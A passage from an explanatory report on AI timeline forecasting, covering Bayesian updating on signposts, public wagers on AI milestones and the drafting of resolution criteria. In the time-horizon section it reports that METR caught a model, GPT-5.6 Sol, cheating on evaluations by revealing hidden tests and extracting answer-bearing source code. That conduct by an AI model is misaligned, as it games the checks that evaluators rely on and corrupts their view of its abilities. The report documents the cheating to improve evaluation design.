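The second win adds three percentage points after the first, though it would have added 15 on its own. If an AI wins one competition and loses the other, the forecast returns to 25%. The error from multiplying the ratios grows quickly with more milestones. Multiplying the ratios for five wins, each with a ratio of 2, would raise this forecast from 25% to 91%, but if the five always came together, the right answer would still be 40%. A forecaster with several related signposts should therefore commit in advance to a forecast for each combination, as the superforecasters did for the sixteen endings of their conditional tree.

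Agreement between forecasting methods raises the same difficulty. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of dating the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, had given nearly the same answer "independently", and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and all three feed into one model with the same assumptions about computing power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters. Kokotajlo also noted that the pace of *AI 2027* agreed with the other three methods, but uplift, revenue and time horizons are among the measures used to calculate that pace. Agreement among these four methods is stronger evidence than one method alone, but considerably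 weaker than agreement among four independent methods would be.

### Whether forecasters move as they said they would

There is little evidence on whether people who promise to change an AI timeline by a certain amount go on to do so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how political experts respond when their forecasts fail, but few AI forecasters have made a promise exact enough to check. The studies of AI risk described earlier give some reason to doubt that people would keep such promises, because participants' answers shifted a good deal with time and further thought.

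The AI Futures Project has the fullest public record of revisions. Its timelines lengthened over 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" That promise did not specify what evidence would change the forecast or by how much.

A reply to a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* was more specific. It said that "much shorter timelines" would be likely if METR's trend were very obviously growing faster than exponentially, and that a solid trend in uplift would be better evidence still. The August update added uplift and revenue to the model, so the group followed its stated plan for what to watch. But the update also made clear that the group's forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The authors had previously differed on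 this assumption, so the new medians are less directly comparable with older ones.

A much bigger revision came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They also forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human ones alone. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They moved in the direction that the earlier reply had indicated, but nobody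 can say whether they moved by the right amount, because they had not said in advance how far they would move.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but described many of them as people "fixing their failure to update previously". He argued that AI companies had already reported fast internal progress, so METR's confirmation should not have been such a surprise. Forecasters could have helped to settle whether he was right by stating beforehand how likely they thought that confirmation was and what timeline they would hold after it.

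*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four open or too early to judge, and it states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Readers can check whether the verdicts change as promised, but a verdict of "on track" doesn't specify a probability for AGI.

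Checking whether forecasters converge is a poor substitute for checking whether they updated as they promised. A reader of the August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not drawn closer despite years of shared evidence, and asked which milestones would resolve the difference. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning" but named no milestone. Still, a lasting gap doesn't show that either of them has ignored the evidence, because if two people accept the same likelihood ratio for every new result, the ratio between their odds stays the same.

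## Public wagers on AI milestones

Two forecasters who want to bet on their disagreement have to name a milestone, because a bet on a general difference in outlook can't be settled. They also need a deadline, someone to judge the outcome, and odds they both accept. A wager therefore includes most of what a signpost needs, and both sides have a reason to read the wording carefully because either may have to pay.

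### How odds limit what each side can believe

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three other people agreed on X to a bet about explosive economic growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier.

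MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. If MacAskill thinks the chance of such growth is p, his average gain is

40,000 × p − 10,000 × (1 − p) = 50,000 × p − 10,000

On average, MacAskill gains only if his chance of winning is above 20%, and Moll gains only if it is below 20%. At exactly 20%, both break even. A bettor's break-even chance of winning is always their own stake divided by the total of both stakes. The odds don't show how far either man's estimate is from 20%.

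In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two people staked $5,000 against $25,000, which puts the break-even probability of a crash at 16.7%. This matched neither person's published estimate. The one who would profit from a crash gave it about a 25% chance, and the other gave it about 4%.

### Four wagers and where they stand

The oldest of the four wagers dates from 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. They made the bet through Long Bets, which Wired described at the time as a project that keeps the terms of long wagers in public view. According to its entry for *Bet 1* (2002), $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Under the rules in *A Wager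 on the Turing Test* (2002), the Long Now Foundation administers the wager.

The test requires each of three judges to interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. According to *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, no other Turing test counts toward the bet. Kurzweil kept to these strict terms in 2014, when he could have claimed an early win because people said a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that he said he had not won. The bet is still open. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

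In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a post that gave a better than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen. Four were test or competition results: more than 80% on every subject in MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), more than 90% on MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems), more than 80% on a set of hard coding problems, and an Olympiad gold medal. The other three were a training run of enormous size or cost, a robot that could reliably do the dishes, and a Tesla that drove itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

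Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on where AI would stand at the start of 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on where it would stand at the start of 2030. Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023, though he did not think he had strictly lost yet, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

Barnett took the optimistic side of another bet, with the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted that AI would live up to its publicity. ChatGPT had scored a D on one of Caplan's labour economics midterms. Caplan published the terms of the bet in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. He will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A on at least five, and Caplan wins $500 if it doesn't. Caplan marks the exams himself, so Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an unfair exam with an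 older one. The bet appears to be still open.

The fourth wager, from 30 December 2024, is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their article *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three others are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Brundage needs at least one of these three to win, because the list has only seven other tasks.

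A panel that both Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage accept will decide their bet, and the decision may take months. The panel can count a task as achieved even if nobody has attempted it, as long as AI could have done it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. In January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was a 17% chance that Brundage would win.

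The table gives the break-even probability for each bet whose terms specify what both sides put in.

| Event | Stake of the side betting on it | Stake of the other side | Break-even | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American output per person grows 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | Open |
| At least two of seven events happen by January 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
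| At least two of the same events happen by January 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| AI gets an A on five of six exams by January 2029 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Apparently open |
| AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 90.9% | Open |

These limits can be very loose. Barnett needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even, and he said when he took it that he expected to lose. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from their odds. The odds imply only that Marcus gave Brundage less than a 90.9% chance of winning, which is consistent with either 80% or 1%. Both men also promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities.

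### Money that comes too late

Helm-Burger stood to make $500 on a stake of $1,500 over almost eight years, or about 4% a year. A commenter pointed out that he could expect more from an index fund. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts, which would let the parties settle up more often. The growth bettors instead put no money aside, and they linked the payments to consumer prices so that inflation would not reduce their value. However, a winner in 2034 will be relying on a promise more than seven years old.

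The problem is worse when one side expects the world to end, because that side could not collect its winnings if it were right. Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay first. He made such a bet with Yudkowsky in 2017, and *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second one with Greg Colbourn. Caplan has paid Colbourn $250. If the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, Colbourn will pay Caplan $500, adjusted for inflation. Ignoring interest, the bet is worthwhile for Colbourn if he thinks the chance of the world ending by then is above 50%.

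The bet is also a loan at a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. Someone who could borrow $250 elsewhere at 10% would owe about $366 after four years, so that loan would be better even if they were certain that the world was about to end. Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he takes this as a sign that they don't fully believe their own predictions. But lenders want security. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, one person could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency. Another argued that locking up $2 as a guarantee to receive $1 now makes no sense for someone who expects never to get the $2 back. Prepayment works best between people who trust each other to repay, which may be why the sums are so small.

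### Unequal means and unanswered offers

The same sum also matters more to some bettors than to others. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged a man who could lose that much without noticing. The engineer behind *A bet for Samo Burja* had left a well-paid job to work on AI safety and could not afford an impressive stake, so the engineer offered generous odds instead, $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. The break-even probability is 90.9%, the same as Brundage's, but the engineer chose those odds partly to make a small bet interesting.

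People often offer public wagers to win an argument. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (2026), deBoer complained that a wager was now the only way to get anyone to take scepticism seriously. People can easily take a refusal to bet as an admission of doubt. When so few people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, one reader wondered whether those who talked about short timelines really believed in them.

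However, refusing that offer was consistent with the post that provoked it. The post gave a probability of just over 30%, while a taker needed more than 50% for the 2026 bet or 75% for the 2030 one to expect a profit. Barnett replied that his events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should consider those events much more likely. He later said that few people had looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak they were. Some people also said they would have little use for the winnings. An offer that nobody accepts is therefore poor evidence of what the other side thinks.

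### Disagreements that don't fit into a bet

Bettors also have to leave out anything they can't adjudicate or can't both assess. Barnett and Besiroglu mostly chose benchmarks because people who expect an abrupt takeoff and people who expect a gradual one could both bet on them. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the result to depend on hardware or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. Both decisions made a bet possible but removed some of the evidence that would matter most to someone who expects the physical world to slow AI down.

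Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the Olympiad bet after a longer search. Christiano thought many other questions bore on their larger disagreements about AI progress, but they could not find one on which their forecasts differed. They also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could risk a surprising prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve before what Christiano called "the end of days".

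Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train a single model. These were not really disagreements, because Christiano did not expect many such programmers either, and he thought that spending on that scale would come only after the main danger from AI had passed or struck.

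They did disagree about a third suggestion, that the world economy would double within four years before the world ended. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the end was too close to allow four years of growth. Christiano found it unsatisfying to pay out just before the end, on rather arbitrary conditions. He was willing to look for softer versions, such as a $1 billion training run, because he thought that events usually weaken a worldview modestly and seldom refute it. By the time the market on the Olympiad bet resolved, one reader had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

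Bettors can also wager on the large question and accept a subjective ruling. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan owes Karnofsky $5,000 if, in Caplan's own judgment, any of several dramatic economic changes has plausibly happened by the end of 2044. This keeps the bet close to what they disagree about, but it works only because Karnofsky trusts Caplan to rule against himself.

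### What the losers wrote afterwards

In March 2023, Barnett said that his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The bet seems to have had little to do with this change. After a model did unexpectedly well on MATH in 2022, he downloaded the problems and found that many were routine. He then cut his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%, mainly because the test now looked easy to him, but shortened his timeline by only a few years.

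Barnett made the larger change in December 2022. *Updating my AI timelines* attributes it to his experience with ChatGPT, a forecasting model he had built, the fact that almost everyone else was updating, and a lower estimate of how long regulation would delay AI. A reader later argued that since Barnett had conceded the bet, he should believe the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI by 2025–2029. Barnett disagreed because he still saw a wide gap between passing tests and transforming society. He and Besiroglu had never said what losing would imply for their timelines, so the terms of the bet could not settle the argument.

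*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a later podcast that presented Barnett as the advocate of short timelines. His median there was 2035–2040, but this was for American economic growth above 5%, a much lower threshold than the 30% world growth in his 2047 forecast.

Caplan's exam forecast moved even further, though he has not lost his bet. Three months after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A. Barnett had graded GPT-4's answers himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and was not yet sure that AI could win the bet. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that relying on base rates had failed and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If AI had an independent 90% chance of an A on each exam, Caplan would have about an 11% chance of winning.

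He also wrote that an even mix of As and Bs by 2029 would not have surprised him. If AI had a 50% chance of an A on each exam, it would get at least five As out of six only 11% of the time, so Caplan may have gone from about 89% confident of winning to about 89% confident of losing. The earlier figure depends on his memory after the surprise, and hindsight bias may have made him remember expecting better results than he had. GPT-4 then got another A on a new exam (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). Yet in 2026 Caplan still scoffed at the idea that AI might cause human extinction. The exam bet didn't commit him to a different view, and exams may be a poor guide to extinction risk anyway.

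Caplan had earlier won a bet on unemployment against the economist Tyler Cowen, who complained afterwards that such bets become about the bettors' relative status. In the comments on Caplan (2016), one reader thought this was sour grapes, while another noted that Cowen had needed only a 9% chance of winning to accept the odds. Someone who expects to lose nine times out of ten should change their mind very little after one loss. The same applies to Barnett's 2030 bet.

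### The wording as the main product

The terms of a bet are perhaps its most useful product. Moll made his first proposal on 14 August 2026, and by the next day he and MacAskill had added two important clauses. One requires growth to be measured from the previous peak. Without it, 15% growth after a 10% contraction would have counted, although the economy would have been only 3.5% larger than before the contraction. The other counts only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. Each bettor had a reason to look for ways the other could win on a technicality.

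The bettors also chose the data series and wrote a special rule for results between 14.5% and 15.5%. Other forecasters can use this wording without staking money, much as Metaculus has done with the Turing test and with Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks. But the bettors have not yet chosen who would settle a dispute, and growth from any cause would count, even if it had nothing to do with AI.

Barnett and Besiroglu's terms show the risk of letting one side draft a bet. They wrote detailed rules, including one for emailing a robot's inventor to ask whether the robot met their standard, but still chose benchmarks that Barnett later considered poor, and he came to think that writing a good bet on timelines was extremely hard. A taker then asked to cancel the 2030 bet if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Another reader asked whether OpenAI had already done so by spending months testing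 GPT-4 before its release, and the taker wasn't sure.

A named judge also helps when one side declares victory too soon. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Scott Alexander recounts betting a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would get at least three of five complicated scenes exactly right. Alexander claimed victory within three months, but outside graders judged only one scene correct. In 2025, the judge he and Vitor had named at the start agreed that he had won.

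Vitor had called the problem "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would require solving AI as a whole. Alexander took his win as support for his view that understanding is a deeper kind of pattern-matching, though the same generator still failed on a harder scene. The two had agreed exactly which pictures would count, but not what either would conclude from the result. Marcus and Brundage went a little further by agreeing that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but neither wrote down what new date for transformative AI he would adopt if that happened.

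## Writing resolution criteria and the disputes that vague ones cause

Good resolution criteria let a third party decide the answer without asking the author what they meant. Naming a trusted source and a number may not be enough. In a list of predictions about AI in 2026, Manifold (2025) gives one-line criteria for whether "the METR time horizon will exceed X hours". They set the success rate at 50% and link to a source, but they turned out to leave out a lot when applied to one model in June 2026.

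### One model with three time horizons

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and uses their average successful time as each task's length. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length:

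P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

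METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the horizon depends on how it scores these attempts:

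| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | "Is it above 24 hours?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The three estimates differ so much because the suite has few long tasks. If a model cheats on several of them, counting those attempts as failures lowers the curve for long tasks, while counting them as successes leaves few failures to lower it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

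A question that specified METR's standard method would have resolved No. But both published intervals include 24 hours, so that resolution would not have shown whether the model's true horizon was longer or shorter. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust and had warned since May that values above 16 hours were unreliable, so a judge could reasonably have refused to use any of them.

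Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) shows that more careful wording can still leave the outcome unclear. Its author expected METR to add harder tasks, so the market relies on METR's "headline" result and may close without an answer if later tests are too different to compare. But it has no rule about cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol would fall in the 8–12 hour range if cheating counts as failure and in the top range of 24 hours or more if it doesn't.

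A comment on that market reports a rough poll of about a dozen METR staff on what the horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have an unambiguous answer. If a forecaster learns nothing when the question closes without an answer, a 40% chance of that outcome removes 40% of the question's value of information.

### From an idea to candidate questions

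The writers who turned expert interviews into questions for McCaslin and colleagues used a template meant to catch such problems early. For each idea, one writer drafted several versions of the question from the interview notes, colleagues commented, and the interviewer had the final say. The writers wanted to keep as much of the expert's meaning as possible while making the question easy to resolve.

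The template starts with several ways of making the idea concrete. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI will come soon after AI develops good research judgement. This would be a timely signpost, because METR tested something similar in 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful.

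For each version, the writer imagines a false positive, where the question resolves Yes but the idea hasn't come true, and a false negative, where it resolves No but the idea has come true.

| Possible question | False positive | False negative | Can someone resolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a leading conference accept a paper by an AI? | A company submits hundreds and announces the one that got in | The conference bans AI authors | Acceptance is easy to confirm, but a person may have supplied the idea |
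| Will most AI researchers in a survey say that AI has good research judgement? | Respondents go by the headlines | Respondents raise their standards as AI improves | Yes, though each respondent decides what "good" means |
| Will specialists find an AI's design for an evaluation useful? | One design out of thousands is good by luck | Nobody runs the test | Yes, if someone pays the specialists |

The third version looks best because a writer can fix its false positive by requiring more designs and its false negative by naming someone to run the test.

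The template also addresses how much work a question makes for its readers. The question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life resolves Yes if any of five alternatives happens. Each alternative covers a case the others would miss, but a forecaster with 20 minutes has to estimate the chances of all five and how much they overlap.

Finally, the writers changed thresholds or removed conditions that made either answer too likely. Removing a condition usually made the question easier to read, but it can also remove the expert's point, as it did when they dropped the requirement of a poor official response from that same question.

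### What AND and OR do to a question

Joining two conditions with AND makes a Yes resolution less likely, and joining them with OR makes it more likely. McCaslin and colleagues recommend AND for combining weak signs, which usually appear when the outcome is coming but often appear when it isn't. They suggest OR for strong signs, which rarely appear unless the outcome is coming but are often absent even when it is.

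Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 40% chance. A common sign appears in 90% of the futures where transformative AI arrives by then and 50% of the others. For a rare sign, the figures are 20% and 2%. Assume that two signs of the same kind are independent within each group of futures. The table shows how much of the forecaster's uncertainty each question would remove on average.

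| Question | Common signs | Rare signs |
|---|---|---|
| Does one particular sign appear? | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Do both appear (AND)? | 23.8% | 2.0% |
| Does at least one appear (OR)? | 10.4% | 13.5% |

Joining signs with "and" when the question needs "or", or the reverse, makes the question worse than asking about one sign alone. If the signs usually appear together, either word makes less difference.

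In the 2024 question set, ten questions about alignment combined themes in ways that the platform questions had not. Eight joined conditions with AND and two with OR. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions combine conditions, because independent information can nearly always add something. But each extra condition gives people another thing to dispute.

The question about whether there will be no aligned AGI by 2070 resolves Yes if no AGI exists or if every AGI that exists is unaligned. This helps explain why the experts and superforecasters may have pictured opposite worlds when they answered it. A timeline signpost should ask about the two outcomes separately.

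### A signpost drafted from start to finish

The table takes the research-judgement idea through ten drafts. The details are invented, and each row adds to the one before it.

| Draft | Addition | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AI will develop good research judgement" | This is the loose idea |
| 2 | By the end of 2028, an AI designs an evaluation that specialists find useful | Almost any impressive result could count as good judgement |
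| 3 | The AI writes 20 designs, and at least 10 must be useful | One design could succeed by luck |
| 4 | Five specialists rate the designs without knowing which come from people, and three must be willing to build a design for it to count | Raters could favour one side, and calling a design "useful" costs them nothing |
| 5 | The instructions and rating form are version 1, published with the question | Someone could use an easier test with the same name |
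| 6 | The AI may search the web and run code, with no human help and up to $5,000 of computing per design | A team of researchers could help, or a company could spend millions |
| 7 | The tester picks the topics after the model's training ends, and copied designs fail | The model could repeat an evaluation from its training data or the web |
| 8 | An outside group runs the test and can publish without the developer's approval, and a design fails if the model breaks a rule to produce it | The developer could hide a failure, or people could argue over how to score cheating |
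| 9 | The tester chooses three models and tests each once | Developers could retry until one passed |
| 10 | A second group takes over if the first can't run the test, and the question closes without an answer if neither does | People could mistake the lack of a test for a failure by AI |

The eighth draft applies two lessons from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The first is to choose the rule for handling cheating before anyone sees which result it produces. The second is about the evaluator's independence, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

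Limiting retries can greatly reduce the chance that a model passes by luck. A model that produces a useful design 30% of the time has a 4.8% chance of producing at least 10 useful designs in 20 attempts. If developers could enter 20 such models, the chance that at least one would pass is 63%. With three models, it is 14%.

The required number of useful designs should come last, once the rest of the test is clear. Suppose again that the forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 40% chance and makes these estimates:

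| Useful designs needed | Chance of Yes if transformative AI arrives by 2040 | Chance of Yes otherwise | Overall chance of Yes | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 95% | 75% | 83% | 6% |
| 10 of 20 | 60% | 20% | 36% | 12% |
| 18 of 20 | 15% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 4% |

Ten is the best of the three for this forecaster. The final text reads:

"In November 2028, the testing group named here will choose the three public AI models it considers most capable and test each once, using version 1 of the attached instructions. Each model will design 20 evaluations of AI on topics that the group picks after the model's training has ended. The model may search the web, run code and spend up to $5,000 on computing per design, but no person may help it. Five specialists will rate its designs, mixed with 20 by people, without knowing who wrote which. A design counts as useful if at least three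 of the specialists would build it, unless it copies an existing evaluation or the model breaks a rule to produce it. The question resolves Yes if any model produces at least 10 useful designs, and No if none does. The group will publish the results and logs by 31 January 2029 without needing any developer's approval. If it can't run the test by the end of 2028, the second group named here will do so by 31 March 2029. If neither group runs the test, the question closes without an answer. I give Yes a 36% chance. My probability of transformative AI by 2040 is 40%. I will raise it to 67% after a Yes, lower it to 25% after a No, and leave it unchanged if there is no answer."

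The text is long but still has gaps. The five specialists might disagree about what counts as copying, for example, and an unusually strict panel might reject most of the human designs too. Requiring the AI to do at least as well as the human designers would account for a strict panel but add another condition to forecast. At some point the writer has to stop adding clauses and trust the people who will run the test.

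### Who decides the answer

A published measurement is the easiest way to resolve a forecast, because everyone can look up the same number and no judge can favour one side. Feedback can also come quickly. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

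People produce measurements and can revise them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53 others. In March it corrected a statistical mistake. METR's staff also review suspicious runs by hand, so its published number already reflects some of the human judgement that a question writer may have hoped to avoid. The number can also be very imprecise. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

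The publisher may also skip the model that a question is about. METR's list of models without a time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 METR 50% time horizon* allows for this by counting version 4.7 or 4.75, but not version 5, if METR skips version 4.6.

A change of test is harder to plan for. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* accepts a new METR suite if it is a "clear successor" whose tasks are about as difficult as older tasks of the same length. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. If open-ended tasks are harder for AI than tidy ones of the same length, traders could argue about whether the new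 suite qualifies.

When no test covers an idea, a question can be resolved by a named person's judgment. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions is whether, by 2030, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith will say he is at least 90% confident that an APS system exists. Carlsmith defined the term, which means roughly an AI that has advanced capabilities, makes plans and understands its strategic position. Few people could apply the definition better, and anyone can check what he has said. If he is unavailable, a panel nominated by people who were Open Philanthropy researchers in 2022 will decide.

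The drawback is that forecasters now have to predict Carlsmith's judgment as well as AI progress. If such a system existed and he were 85% sure of it, the question would resolve No. He might also be slow to announce a view or become more cautious over the years. A panel reduces the effect of one person's habits, but its members have to agree on how to decide.

Some question writers have proposed a standing "resolution council", which would give its best estimate when nobody publishes a reliable figure. It could estimate the computing power behind the largest training run, or how much the Chinese government spends on training AI. If someone paid for the research, the council would make it possible to score many important questions. It would help less with questions such as how likely the next generation of models is to cause a catastrophe, because the council might know no more than the forecasters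 did.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead relies on a vote of its expert panel. For its question, AGI exists once more than half the panelists agree that a commercial AI system meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

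The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority vote would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of a vote by 2050 at only 40%, because the date applies only if the vote happens.

A large vote limits the influence of any one judge, and the experts can use evidence that no single test covers. But the word "every" means that AI must surpass people in all those occupations, so one exception is enough for a No. Some panelists would probably vote Yes anyway once AI had surpassed people in nearly all of them, while others would follow the literal wording. The panel's membership will also change before 2100. The resolution date will be when the experts agree, which could be years after the AI arrives.

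For most timeline signposts, the best approach is to resolve by a published number first and have a named panel decide disputed cases. The criteria should specify what the panel may decide. Forecasters have much less to guess if the panel can rule only on whether a model cheated than if it can rule on whether the result "really" counts.

### When a result fits the words but not the idea

A question can resolve correctly by its text without measuring what its author cared about. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves Yes if an AI satisfies Metaculus' criteria for general AI but the market's creator thinks calling it AGI would be absurd. If the creator is unsure, a small poll of AI safety researchers may decide. The price in one copy was 76%, though only seven people had traded. Wording disputes over the Olympiad medal and over ARC-AGI-3's two test set-ups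 raise the same problem.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, similarly argues that time-horizon tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. METR says much the same about its tasks, and METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A question that requires a horizon above 24 hours could therefore resolve yes while AI still struggled with an ordinary day's work in most offices. However, people may give AI messier jobs as it improves, which would make its record inside companies look worse.

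When money or scores are at stake, judges should usually resolve a question by its written criteria rather than its spirit. Forecasters can read the criteria in advance but can't know how a judge will interpret the spirit, and a judge with that freedom could choose the outcome they hoped for. If the criteria produce an absurd result, the question's author can write a better one next time.

The promised change to a timeline needs more care. Take the 36% chance of Yes in the finished draft, and suppose that a quarter of those successes would come through some technicality that tells the forecaster nothing. In those cases the forecast of transformative AI should stay at 40%. For the average after a Yes to be 67%, a genuine success would have to raise it to about 76%:

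0.75 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.67

After the question resolves Yes, the forecaster will probably learn which kind of success it was and want to use 76% or 40%. Either would be reasonable, but a forecaster who dislikes the result can nearly always find a technicality. The forecaster can prevent this by listing the exceptions in advance, for example by promising to stay at 40% if more than half of the useful designs are small variations on one idea. Other people can then check whether the exception applies.

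### Clarifying a question that is already open

The Manifold market *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time for at least four months before 2026* had unclear resolution criteria. One trader thought it would resolve Yes if no model that year reached 3.5 hours. Another checked whether each new leading model had doubled the horizon of a leader less than six months older, and concluded that the market could not yet resolve Yes. While the market was open, a trader asked its creator whether the 50% or the 80% horizon counted, how the answer would be calculated, and whether the market could resolve early. The creator chose the 50% horizon and described a test that would have to hold for four months in a row.

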